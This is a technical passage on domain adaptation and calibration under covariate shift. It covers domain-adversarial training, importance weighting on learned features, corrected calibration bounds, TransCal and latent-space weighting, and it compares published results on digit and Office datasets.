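Using about three million original features, a linear classifier could tell newspaper text from biomedical text with an error rate of about 5%. Random combinations of these features made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but also scrambled the information about words that the task required. Structural correspondence learning, which describes each feature by how often it occurs alongside features common in both kinds of text, brought source and target as close as the random combinations did and kept most of the useful information.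 A feature map must therefore support a low error on the source as well as a small distance between source and target.

### Training the map adversarially

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) combined the two requirements into one training objective in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Ganin and Lempitsky had introduced the method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The method uses three networks. An encoder computes the features z, a label classifier predicts the label from z, and a domain discriminator takes z as input instead of the raw data.

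Let L_y be the average of −log(probability given to the true label) over labelled source examples. Let L_d be the corresponding loss of the discriminator, averaged over source inputs and over target inputs and added together. The three networks then have different goals:

- The label classifier minimises L_y.
- The discriminator minimises L_d.
- The encoder minimises L_y − γL_d, where γ > 0 sets how much alignment counts.

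The discriminator is trained to lower L_d and the encoder to raise it, so the goal of training is a saddle point rather than a minimum. Suppose that raising one encoder parameter increases L_y at a rate of 0.3 and L_d at a rate of 0.5. With γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter changes by −0.1 × (0.3 − 0.5) = +0.02. This makes the label loss slightly worse and the two distributions harder for the discriminator to tell apart. Minimizing both losses would have changed the parameter by −0.08 and made the distributions easier to tell apart.

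Ganin and colleagues implement this with a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so standard training software performs all three updates in one pass.

If the encoder succeeds completely, source and target features have the same distribution, and the best discriminator trained on equal numbers of each outputs 0.5 everywhere. A badly trained discriminator might also do this, even if the distributions differ. For the theory to apply, the discriminator must be able to represent every function that the label classifier can.

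In a small experiment, the source data were two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per label, and the target data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source crescents but misclassified part of the target. The adversarial network, with the same number of units and γ = 6, classified every point in both sets correctly. So a single rule could label both sets, as covariate shift requires, but the ordinary network, trained only on the source labels, did not find it.

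Ganin and colleagues aimed at accuracy and did not study calibration. In the ideal case, z has the same distribution in source and target, and the label probabilities given z are the same in both. The pair (z, y) then also has the same distribution in both, so any confidence computed from z is exactly as well calibrated on the target as on the source. No reweighting is needed, because every weight on z equals 1. In practice alignment is always incomplete, so weights are still useful.

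### A bound on the target calibration error

Park and colleagues combined importance weighting with a learned feature map. They derived a bound on the model's calibration error under the target distribution that accounts for errors in the weights, then based a training procedure on that bound.

Write L = ‖f(x) − y‖² for the squared error of one prediction, let ŵ be the estimated weight, and assume that no weight exceeds U. Calibration error is only one part of the squared error, so

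E_q‖f(x) − c(x)‖² ≤ E_q[L] = E_p[wL] = E_p[ŵL] + E_p[(w − ŵ)L].

Here c(x) is the list of label frequencies in the target among inputs with the same output as x. Developers can compute E_p[ŵL] from labelled source examples. The remaining term is the damage done by wrong weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, followed by √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, gives

E_p[(w − ŵ)L] ≤ ½E_p[L²] + ½E_p[(w − ŵ)²].

Park and colleagues then replace L² with L, reasoning that L is at most 1. This is wrong when L covers a full list of probabilities, because a model that gives probability 1 to the wrong label has L = 1² + 1² = 2. The correct bound in this case is L² ≤ 2L, which gives ½E_p[L²] ≤ E_p[L]. The original step is valid if L counts only the probability of the predicted label, as in the recalibration problem the paper also describes.

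The error in the weights depends on the discriminator. With equal pools, let g(x) = 1/(1 + w(x)) be the true probability that x comes from the source, and let ĝ(x) be the discriminator's estimate of it. Since w = 1/g − 1,

w − ŵ = (ĝ − g)/(gĝ).

Neither g nor ĝ falls below 1/(1 + U), so squaring this ratio brings in a factor of at most (1 + U)⁴. Moving from an average over the source to an average over the pool costs at most another factor of 2, which cancels the ½. Let D(ĝ) be the discriminator's mean squared error on the pool, with 1 for source and 0 for target. The average of (ĝ − g)² over the pool is D(ĝ) − D(g), the amount by which the discriminator falls short of the best possible one. Since ŵ + 1 = 1/ĝ, the corrected bound is

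E_q‖f(x) − c(x)‖² ≤ E_p[L/ĝ] + (1 + U)⁴ [D(ĝ) − D(g)].

The published bound has 1/ĝ − ½ where this one has 1/ĝ. The weighted average is over the source, where the labels are. (One version of the paper prints it as an average over the target, which the derivation does not support.)

### What such a loose bound is good for

The bound is nearly useless as a guarantee. If weights go up to U = 9, the factor (1 + U)⁴ is 10,000. A discriminator whose probabilities have a root-mean-square error of only 0.01 then adds 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 to the bound, when the quantity it bounds is at most 2.

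The corrected bound is loose even when the weights are exact. In the A/B example at the second hospital, the model gives confidence 0.90 and is right 75% of the time, so its true calibration error is 2 × 0.15² = 0.045. Its squared error is 0.42 in the target and 0.18 in the source. With a perfect discriminator, the corrected bound is therefore 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60, about 13 times the true calibration error, and most of the excess is refinement loss.

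The bound is more useful as a guide to training. The large factor multiplies only the discriminator's shortfall, so it doesn't affect which discriminator is best. Developers can therefore train the discriminator first, by minimising its squared error, and fit the classifier's temperature afterwards. Squared error suits this purpose because it rewards accurate probabilities, not just correct guesses, and the conversion to weights requires accurate probabilities. The factor also shows how much a smaller U helps. A feature map that lowers the largest weight from 9 to 2 cuts the factor from 10,000 to 81.

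The published term in the bound weights each source example by 1/ĝ − ½, which equals ŵ + ½ instead of ŵ. The paper does not discuss the side effect of minimising the bound with these weights. For the A/B scans, the weights are 0.75 and 4.5 instead of 0.25 and 4. The weighted accuracy is then 0.80, so a temperature fitted this way leaves the model overconfident by 5 points at the second hospital, where the right confidence is 0.75. The extra ½ also acts as a mild form of flattening, which raises the effective sample size from 308 to 500.

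### The training procedure

Park and colleagues start from a classifier that someone has already trained, and keep its last hidden layer as a fixed description of each input. Their procedure then has four steps:

1. Train a small encoder on top of that layer, together with a new label classifier and a discriminator, by the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the discriminator again on the finished features. Park and colleagues found that this gives better weights than the discriminator left over from the adversarial stage, which had been chasing features that kept changing.
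3. Calibrate the discriminator with a temperature of its own, and convert its probabilities into weights.
4. Fit the temperature of the new label classifier on held-out source examples, minimising the weighted squared error.

The original classifier still predicts the labels. The new network supplies only the confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the original classifier's label. Accuracy is therefore the same for every method in the comparison, so any improvement is in calibration.

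Adversarial training can be unstable, and without target labels nobody can check when it has gone wrong. Park and colleagues use dropout to regularize the discriminator and stop training when it becomes too confident. They suggest importance-weighted cross-validation as another way to choose when to stop.

### What the map and the weights each contribute

The experiments used three collections of digits, namely MNIST, SVHN and USPS (another set of handwritten digits), and the three collections of Office-31. Park and colleagues ran each method ten times on the same data. The table gives the mean ECE on the target, with the standard deviation across runs where it exceeds 0.05 points:

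| Source to target | Classifier's error rate | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Weights only | Map only | Map and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| USPS to MNIST | 47.4% | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% ± 1.8 | 17.1% ± 1.0 | 10.6% ± 4.7 |
| MNIST to USPS | 22.5% | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% ± 1.4 | 11.5% ± 1.4 | 10.9% ± 1.5 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 34.1% | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% ± 0.5 | 23.4% ± 0.4 | 21.6% ± 5.4 |
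| MNIST to SVHN | 70.4% | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% ± 9.0 | 3.9% ± 2.0 | 8.6% ± 5.6 |
| Amazon to webcam | 61.7% | 43.8% | 26.7% | 21.8% ± 1.2 | 17.3% ± 2.3 | 13.5% ± 1.6 |
| DSLR to Amazon | 70.1% | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.4% ± 3.2 | 21.3% ± 2.8 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 58.0% | 27.5% | 54.6% | 54.2% | 25.2% ± 1.4 | 19.9% ± 6.5 |

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the feature map. Without any weights, the map calibrates better than temperature scaling on all seven real shifts, although the difference on MNIST to USPS is within the noise. Weights without the map improve calibration a great deal on USPS to MNIST and slightly or moderately on four other shifts, but they worsen it on two, including MNIST to SVHN, where they raise the ECE from 10.3% to 25.5%.

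Adding weights to the map lowers the mean ECE on six of the seven shifts, but three of those gains are smaller than about one and a half standard errors. The other three, on USPS to MNIST, Amazon to webcam and webcam to Amazon, are clear. On the seventh shift, MNIST to SVHN, adding weights clearly raises the ECE, from 3.9% to 8.6%. These results therefore support learning the map much more strongly than they support reweighting after it.

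Park and colleagues trace the large spread on MNIST to SVHN to the discriminator. Its weights for the same source images varied greatly between runs, and nearly all the MNIST images had weights close to zero, so the temperature depended on a few images. The feature map had not fixed the problem of a small effective sample size. On MNIST to USPS the weights varied even more, but many images had substantial weights and the errors averaged out. The data were the same in every run, so the 5.6-point spread on MNIST to SVHN comes only from random choices in training. A developer would see only one run and, without target labels, could not tell whether it was good or bad.

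Weights alone did best only on the shift from USPS to MNIST. Park and colleagues suggest that this shift is small, but that is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 47%. They also say, more convincingly, that weighting helps most when the target resembles the source but is more varied, because some source images then look like the unusual target images and can represent them.

On DSLR to Amazon, the classifier's average confidence on the Amazon photographs was about 65% before calibration, and it was right on 30% of them. Temperature scaling raised the confidence to about 96%. The held-out source set had only 74 photographs. If the classifier made almost no errors on them, that would explain both the increase in confidence and why weighting only reduced the ECE from 66.2% to 65.9%.

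With the map and the weights, the ECE fell to 21.3%, and most of the error was now underconfidence, which contributed 17.2 points, compared with 4.1 from overconfidence. The average confidence was about 17%, but 30% of the predictions were right. That is safer than an average confidence of 96%, but not much better calibrated than ignoring the photograph and giving each of the 31 categories a probability of 1/31, which would have an ECE of about 27%. Park and colleagues report the ECE but not the squared error, so their table cannot show how well the new confidence distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones.

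### Recalibrating an adapted classifier

In Park's procedure, adaptation changes only the confidence. Most developers who align features want better labels, so they need to calibrate the adapted classifier itself. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, found that such classifiers are more accurate on the target than unadapted ones but worse calibrated. They compared a source-only network with several adaptation methods on Office-Home, which has 65 object categories in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and everyday photographs). More accurate methods tended to have higher ECE. They saw the same pattern on Office-31 and ImageNet-Sketch.

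Alignment itself may explain the overconfidence. If source and target features had exactly the same distribution, a classifier's average confidence would be the same on both. A classifier that is calibrated and 95% accurate on the source would then have an average confidence of 95% on the target. If it were right on only 70% of target inputs, its ECE there would be at least 25%. An unadapted network may be less accurate, but its confidence can drop somewhat on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues observed. Reweighting on the aligned features could not correct the adapted classifier's overconfidence, because all the weights would be 1. The drop in accuracy would have to come from label probabilities that differ between source and target at the same z.

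Wang and colleagues' method, TransCal, keeps the adapted classifier fixed and fits one temperature. It estimates the weights with a logistic regression trained on the adapted features, then chooses the temperature that minimises an estimate of the target's ECE computed from weighted held-out source examples. They prefer the ECE to the squared error that Park and colleagues use because squared error mixes calibration with refinement. This matters little for temperature scaling, because changing T relabels the outputs without merging any of them. The refinement loss therefore stays the same, and minimising the squared error also minimises the calibration error. A drawback of the ECE is that it is not an average over examples. The weighting identity applies to the accuracy and confidence in each bin but not to the absolute gap between them, so the weighted estimate is not strictly unbiased,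 although Wang and colleagues assume it is.

TransCal adds two corrections. To reduce bias, it flattens the weights and chooses the exponent λ together with T. The researchers use the same (1 + U)⁴ factor as Park and colleagues to argue that smaller weights mean less bias. But flattening normally adds bias, and reduces it only if the large weights were overestimates. Minimising the estimated ECE also doesn't reliably find the right λ. In the A/B example, the estimate is zero with λ = 1 and T = 2, which is correct for the second hospital, but it is also zero with λ = 0 and T = 1, which makes no correction.

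To reduce variance, TransCal uses control variates, a standard technique in simulation. Let u be a noisy estimate and t another quantity from the same sample whose true mean τ is known. The adjusted estimate is

u* = u − [Cov(u, t)/Var(t)] (t − τ),

and its variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of u, where ρ is the correlation between u and t. TransCal applies this first with the average weight, whose true mean is 1. If the weights in a sample happen to average 1.2, and large weights go with large errors, the estimate is probably too high and the formula lowers it. The method then repeats the adjustment with the accuracy on the source, taking the average confidence as its true mean.

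Both means are approximations, because flattened weights no longer average 1 (in the A/B example with λ = 0.5 they average 0.8) and accuracy equals confidence only if the classifier is calibrated on the source. The adjustment still stabilised the results. On one pair, from art to product pictures, the standard deviation of the ECE across ten runs fell from 2.5 to 0.8 points, and the mean fell from 12.1% to 11.4%.

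The next table averages the ECE over all 12 pairs of styles in Office-Home, for three adaptation methods. CDAN is an adversarial method whose discriminator also receives the classifier's predictions, MCD trains two classifiers to agree on the target, and MDD is based on a theory of margins. Every calibration method used the adapted features:

| Adaptation method | No calibration | Source temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Temperature from target labels |
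|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN | 27.9% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 15.6% | 6.2% |
| MCD | 28.8% | 21.2% | 21.5% | 13.2% | 5.7% |
| MDD | 23.0% | 18.3% | 19.0% | 13.7% | 6.0% |

(The CDAN averages combine the paper's main table with its appendix, because the main table appears to misplace the results for three pairs.)

TransCal had the lowest average of the methods that need no target labels, but with CDAN it did worse than a plain source temperature on four of the 12 pairs. From product pictures to clip art it reached 40.4%, against 32.9% for the source temperature and 4.8% with target labels. A single temperature would have been enough to bring the average down to about 6% (last column), but it is hard to find without target labels. TransCal closes between a fifth and a half of the gap between the source temperature and the one fitted with target labels.

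Park and colleagues' method did slightly worse than the source temperature with all three adaptation methods. This agrees with their own ablation, in which reweighting after alignment was the less dependable part. It is also expected if the features are already well aligned, because the remaining weights are then mostly noise.

The ablation of TransCal also supports this. Averaged over the 12 pairs with CDAN, the ECE was 15.6% for the full method, 16.9% without the flattening exponent and 20.0% without the control variates. Weighting without the control variates was therefore worse than using the source temperature, which gave an ECE of 18.1%.

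TransCal's advantage was larger on some other data. In VisDA-2017, the shift is from computer-generated pictures to real photographs of 12 kinds of object. With MCD as the adaptation method, the ECE was 23.2% with a source temperature and 7.8% with TransCal. On Amazon reviews, where the task is to tell praise from criticism, the average ECE over 12 pairs of product categories was 9.2% with a source temperature and 5.9% with TransCal. Calibrating with target labels would have given 2.2%.

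Wang and colleagues expect the method to fall short when source and target remain far apart after adaptation, or when either dataset is too small to estimate the weights. They also leave open whether it works under label shift.

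## What a feature map can lose

Suppose that a feature map gives A and B scans the same features z. The first hospital still has 80% A scans and the second still has 20%, but no discriminator can detect this difference from z. The features have the same distribution at both hospitals, which is the goal of adversarial alignment, so every weight computed from them is 1. The model's confidence is 0.90 at both hospitals, but at the second it is right on only 75% of these scans.

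### Weights on features are averages

Let z = ψ(x) be the features of x, and let v(z) = q(z)/p(z) be the weight computed on them. The target probability of z is the sum over all inputs that the map sends to z:

q(z) = Σ q(x) = Σ w(x) p(x), summed over x with ψ(x) = z.

Dividing by p(z) turns p(x) into p(x | z), so

v(z) = Σ w(x) p(x | z) = E_p[w(x) | z].

This proves the averaging identity stated earlier. For the merged scans, v(z) is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. Clivio, Feller and Holmes (2024) prove the identity for any source and target with overlap in *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference*.

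By the law of total variance, averaging reduces the mean squared weight by exactly the variance it averages away:

E_p[w²] − E_p[v²] = E_p[Var(w | z)].

In the example, the weights of the merged scans have a variance of 2.25, so merging them lowers the mean squared weight from 3.25 to 1. This raises the effective sample size of 1,000 labels from 308 to 1,000.

This gain can come at the cost of bias. Let a(x) be the probability that the model is right on input x. Weighting on features gives an accuracy of E_p[v a], but the true target accuracy is E_p[w a]. The difference is

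E_p[v a] − E_p[w a] = −E_p[Cov(w, a | z)].

For the merged scans the covariance is −0.15, so the estimate is 0.15 too high. Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, prove this formula for treatment effects and note that it extends to covariate shift. They also bound the size of the error by

√E_p[Var(a | z)] × √E_p[Var(w | z)].

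The second factor is the square root of the reduction in the mean squared weight, so a map that makes the weights much more equal also allows a larger bias. Here the bound is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, which equals the actual error.

### Invariant and sufficient maps

An invariant map makes source and target features have nearly the same distribution. A sufficient map keeps everything in the input that bears on the label. Neither property implies the other, and only sufficiency protects the correction. To see why, take any quantity g(z, y) that depends on the features and the label. Its weighted source average is

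E_p[v(z) g(z, y)] = Σ_z Σ_y g(z, y) p(y | z) q(z).

The true target average uses q(y | z) instead of p(y | z). The two averages are equal for every g only if the label probabilities given the features are the same in source and target at every z that occurs in the target.

With a sufficient map, P(y | x) is the same for all inputs with features z, so changing the mix of those inputs between source and target cannot change p(y | z). A map that preserves the weight w(x) also keeps p(y | z) the same, because inputs with equal weights have the same relative frequencies in source and target. But it leaves the variance of the weights unchanged.

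To compare these maps, suppose that each scan is also either noisy or quiet, independently of its type. Noise has no effect on the disease or on the model's predictions. At the first hospital 20% of scans are noisy, and at the second 80% are. The true accuracy at the second hospital is still 0.75:

| What the map keeps | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 labels | Estimated accuracy |
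|---|---|---|---|
| Type and noise | 10.56 | 95 | 0.75 |
| Only the weight w(x) | 10.56 | 95 | 0.75 |
| Only the type | 3.25 | 308 | 0.75 |
| Only the noise | 3.25 | 308 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 1 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

The best feature map keeps only the type. A map that keeps neither the type nor the noise is perfectly invariant but gives the wrong answer. Unlabelled data cannot distinguish the map that keeps only the type from the one that keeps only the noise, because their weights have the same distribution. Source labels make it possible to tell them apart, since they show that accuracy differs by type and not by noise.

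With overlap, every target input also occurs in the source, so developers can check a map on the source. If the source labels depend on the input only through z, so do the target labels. Developers can also estimate the bias directly by weighting the source labels once on the features and once on the full inputs, then comparing the results. This second check needs the unstable full-input weights that the map was supposed to replace. With 308 effective labels, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a bias of 15 points would be obvious. With the 6.7 effective labels of the earlier example with 20 Gaussian features, the standard error would be about 17 points, so the same bias could go unnoticed.

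A feature map that is sufficient for the label may not be enough to recalibrate an existing classifier. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain shadow are ill, whether or not the scan is noisy, but the classifier predicts "ill" on quiet scans and "healthy" on noisy ones. A map that keeps only the shadow is sufficient for the disease. But the classifier is right on 90% of the quiet scans and 10% of the noisy ones, so its accuracy changes with the share of noisy scans. Weights based on the shadow don't account for this change. Adding the classifier's output to the features solves the problem, because the shadow and the predicted label together determine how often the prediction is right.

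### Perfect alignment with no source error

In the A/B example, source labels are enough to detect the loss of information. But two papers from 2019 give examples in which the classifier is wrong on every target input even though the source error is zero and the source and target features match perfectly.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which the input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right in both domains. The feature map adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones. This spreads both sets of features evenly between 0 and 1, but the label is now 1 above 0.5 in the source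 and below 0.5 in the target. At every point, any classifier that uses only this feature is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 1.

In the bound from Ben-David and colleagues, the map has raised J, the smallest total error over both distributions, from 0 to 1. The features still determine the label within each distribution, but they can no longer be used to tell which of the two rules applies. The two terms that developers can measure are both zero. A classifier that learned the source rule with confidence 1 would have an ECE of 0% on the source and 100% on the target.

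*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example of choosing between two measurements. Suppose a patient has two blood markers, each between −1 and 1, and is ill exactly when the second is positive. The markers always have opposite signs at the first hospital and the same sign at the second. Each marker is spread evenly from −1 to 1 at both hospitals, so keeping either one gives perfect alignment. Each also predicts the disease perfectly at the first hospital. At the second hospital, however, a classifier based on the second marker is always right and one based on the first is always wrong.

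Neither the source labels nor the unlabelled target inputs indicate which marker is right. This is a version of the two-worlds argument, since no pair of readings occurs at both hospitals. Zhao's intervals do not overlap either, so both examples refute the claim that alignment replaces overlap. They do not show that developers would be misled if they had overlap and checked their map for sufficiency.

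### Why keeping everything is no solution

Johansson and colleagues trace the problem to maps that cannot be inverted. The label probability given the features is an average over the inputs that the map merges:

q(y | z) = Σ P(y | x) q(x | z), summed over x with ψ(x) = z.

The source has the same formula with p(x | z), so covariate shift in x does not imply covariate shift in z. The two averages agree for all source and target distributions and all labelling rules only if the map is invertible, meaning that no two inputs share the same features. A sufficient map makes them agree for its particular labelling rule. But an invertible map averages no weights, so it leaves the mean squared weight unchanged, and it cannot bring uncovered target inputs into the region the source covers. A useful map therefore has to discard some information about the input.

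Their bound on the target loss makes this cost explicit. It adds three quantities:

- the source loss, weighted on the features wherever the source density is high enough;
- the maximum loss times the excess share of target features in regions where the source density is too low;
- the information loss, which is the increase in the average target loss when q(y | z) replaces p(y | z).

Developers can estimate the first two terms, but the third depends on target labels. For the merged A/B scans, with a loss of 1 for each wrong prediction, the terms are 0.10, 0 and 0.15, which add up to the true target error of 0.25.

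Johansson and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, maps closer to invertible lose less. They suggest training the map so that another network can reconstruct the input from its features. This would discourage the map from merging A and B, but would also make it keep scanner noise, which increases the variance of the weights for no benefit.

They also argue that requiring equal distributions is stricter than necessary, because weights can correct any difference between distributions that overlap. To test this, they used all ten MNIST digits as the source and removed more and more digits from the target. Removing three leaves an easy weighting problem, with weights of 0 for the missing digits and about 1.43 for the rest. Adversarial training still did steadily worse as they removed digits. When the target digits also had photographs as backgrounds, adversarial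 training helped at first but ended up no better than training on the source alone.

The researchers then kept the learned features and refitted only the final classifier, using target labels. The result was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target. So the features still contained most of the information about the digits, and the failure came from applying the source classifier to them.

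### When the classes occur in different proportions

Removing digits changes the class proportions, and Zhao and colleagues prove that this limits any aligned map. Their bound uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. Let ε_p and ε_q be the source and target error rates of a classifier on z. If the class proportions differ at least as much as the features do, then

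ε_p + ε_q ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²,

where each distance compares source with target. The proof has four steps:

1. The classifier computes its predictions from z, so the predictions cannot differ more between source and target than the features do.
2. In each distribution, the distance between the true class proportions and the predicted ones is at most the square root of the error rate.
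3. The triangle inequality gives d_JS(labels) ≤ d_JS(features) + √ε_p + √ε_q.
4. Since (√ε_p + √ε_q)² is at most 2(ε_p + ε_q), squaring gives the bound.

Suppose that half the patients at the first hospital have a disease and a tenth of those at the second do. The squared distance between these label distributions is 0.147, so if the features are perfectly aligned, a classifier's error rates at the two hospitals must sum to at least 7.3%. This is true even if a classifier using the full scan could make no errors at either hospital.

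A simpler argument gives a much stronger result. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier predicts the disease for the same share r of patients at each. The disease rate is 0.5 at the first hospital and 0.1 at the second, so the classifier's error rates are at least |r − 0.5| and |r − 0.1|, which sum to at least 0.4. A classifier that makes no errors at the first hospital is therefore wrong on at least 40% of patients at the second.

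The argument also applies to calibration. A model calibrated at the first hospital predicts an average risk of 50% there. With perfect alignment, it predicts the same average at the second hospital, which is 40 points too high. Covariate shift often changes class proportions, since a hospital with older patients will usually see more disease.

Alignment can still cause large errors when the class proportions are the same in both distributions. Zhao and colleagues point out that their lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors is zero in the two-interval example, where each label applies to half the inputs in both distributions, but the errors still sum to 1.

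They also trained adversarial networks on four pairs of digit collections with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, although ordinary overtraining could produce a similar curve. Under either explanation, monitoring source accuracy would not reveal the decline.

Partial alignment is a compromise between accuracy and invariance. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) derives limits on which combinations of the two a feature map can achieve, and uses randomisation to reach combinations between those of two existing maps.

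### Learning a sufficient map first

In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) aim for sufficiency and use the weights to correct the remaining shift. Their method has three stages, and the theory assumes that each uses separate data. The first stage learns a map from labelled source examples, rewarding statistical dependence between features and label and penalising features whose distribution is far from a standard Gaussian. The second trains a discriminator on the features to estimate v(z), and the third fits a classifier on z with the weighted loss. Unlike Park and colleagues' procedure, the method never trains the map to make source and target look alike.

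For two labels and the logistic loss, they bound the expected excess target loss, which is the loss above that of the best predictor using the full input:

excess loss ≤ 4C + 2L E_p|v̂ − v| + 2Bb + a.

C measures how easily the classifier can fit noise in the weighted sample, L is the largest possible loss, v̂ is the estimated weight, and B is the largest logit allowed. (The bound averages every term over the training data.) The last two terms depend on what the map loses:

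- b = E_q|p(1 | z) − q(1 | z)| is the label mismatch, the average difference between the source and target label probabilities at the same features;
- a is the excess loss of the best available classifier on z, even with the correct target probabilities.

At logit h the loss is log(1 + exp(h)) − hy, so replacing one label probability with another changes the average loss by h times their difference. This change is at most B times the size of that mismatch.

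If the label for the merged A/B scans is whether the prediction is right, then b = |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.15 and a is about 0.03. B must be at least log 19, or 2.94, to allow for the true probability of 0.95. The bound is therefore 0.92, even with exact weights and unlimited data. The actual excess loss is about 0.13, so the bound is loose, but it shows that more data cannot remove the error caused by a bad map.

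If the learned map is exactly sufficient, b disappears. With n labelled examples for the classifier and about as many inputs for the discriminator, the excess loss then shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−β/(2β + d)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features and β is the smoothness of both the label probabilities and the weights. Without a map, the number of raw inputs p replaces d. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data for d = 5, and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much for p = 100.

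This comparison leaves out the difficulty of finding the map. When Jiao and colleagues include it, under further assumptions, the bound gains a term whose rate again depends on p. So in general, their theory moves the problem of high dimension to the first stage instead of solving it.

They do solve it in a special case where exactly one of the p inputs affects the label. The probability of selecting the wrong input falls exponentially with the number of labels used to learn the map. They then compare the weighting methods for a classifier that gives everyone the same probability. In large samples, each irrelevant input that shifts multiplies the excess loss from weighting on all inputs by 1 + τ²/3, where τ is the strength of the shift. Weighting on only the relevant input avoids this factor. For twenty irrelevant inputs with τ = 0.9, which moves the mean of each from 0.50 to 0.65, the combined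 factor is about 119.

### Accuracy with and without the map

Jiao and colleagues tested four variants of their method on two artificial datasets, three small tables of real data and Office-Caltech, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources. The figures are accuracies on the target:

| Dataset | Map, weights on features | Map, weights on inputs | Map, no weights | No map, weights on inputs |
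|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 97.0% | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.7% |
| Moon | 91.1% | 81.6% | 84.8% | 71.7% |
| Blood | 74.4% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 50.6% |
| Breast cancer | 92.2% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| Haberman | 70.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Office-Caltech | 68.9% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 37.0% |

Weighting on features was the most accurate variant on all six datasets, though some of the differences may be very small. The breast cancer accuracies, for example, are all multiples of 1/64, so the lead there could come from a single case.

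The comparison with other methods depended on how the image network started. From random parameters, the method was more accurate than ordinary unweighted training on all ten Office-Caltech transfers. Developers would normally start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, however, and the results were then much worse:

| Source to target | Unweighted training | Adversarial alignment | Weights on features |
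|---|---|---|---|
| Other three to Amazon | 95.8% | 95.8% | 85.9% |
| Other three to Caltech | 87.5% | 87.5% | 76.9% |
| Other three to webcam | 100.0% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| Other three to DSLR | 91.5% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| Amazon to webcam | 79.7% | 81.4% | 57.6% |
| DSLR to webcam | 81.4% | 100.0% | 93.2% |
| Webcam to DSLR | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Amazon to DSLR | 83.9% | 64.5% | 71.9% |
| DSLR to Amazon | 73.3% | 88.5% | 63.0% |
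| Webcam to Amazon | 78.5% | 83.8% | 55.7% |

The method trailed unweighted training on eight of the ten transfers, and adversarial alignment also on eight. One possible explanation is that pretrained features already contain most of what the task needs, and learning a new map from a few source labels discards some of it. The tests cannot confirm this, because they compare complete training procedures and Jiao and colleagues did not measure how sufficient their maps were.

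The results are also an imperfect test of the theory. Jiao and colleagues note that the differences between the Office-Caltech collections do not by themselves establish covariate shift. They also flattened the weights, although their theory assumes full weighting.

More importantly for calibration, these experiments measured only accuracy. Merging the A and B scans changes no predicted labels, so accuracy at the second hospital is 75% with or without the merge. An accuracy test would not reveal that the map leaves confidence 15 points too high. Higher accuracy does not imply better calibration in practice either. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes current adaptation methods as prone to improving accuracy while making confidence less reliable, the same pattern Wang and colleagues found in 2020.

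## The case for lowering confidence far from the training data

Reweighting and feature maps are both meant to make source labels informative about the target. If the source has no inputs like a given target input, this requires assumptions that cannot be tested on the source data, as the two-worlds argument showed. The alternative is to lower the model's confidence on such inputs instead of extrapolating.

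With two possible labels and no information about which is right, the cautious forecast gives each a probability of 0.5. Its log loss, −log₂(probability given to the true label), is 1 bit whichever label is true. A forecast that gives one label 0.95 has a loss of 0.07 bits if that label is true and 4.3 bits if it is not. Any forecast other than 0.5 has a loss above 1 bit under one of the two labels, so 0.5 has the smallest worst-case loss. If the model picks its label at random, a confidence of 0.5 is also calibrated whatever the true labels are, because the pick is right half the time, and no higher confidence has that guarantee.

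### A game against the worst labels

Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, extend this reasoning to inputs about which the source contains some information. They describe a game between two players. The first chooses a forecast f(y | x). The second then chooses label probabilities g(y | x) that make the first player's log loss on the target as large as possible:

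min_f max_g E_q[−Σ_y g(y | x) log f(y | x)].

The second player must match certain statistics of the labelled source data,

E_p[Σ_y g(y | x) s(x, y)] = c,

where s(x, y) is a list of quantities, such as the label multiplied by the patient's age, and c holds their source averages. Any labelling that agrees with these averages is allowed, however strange it looks elsewhere.

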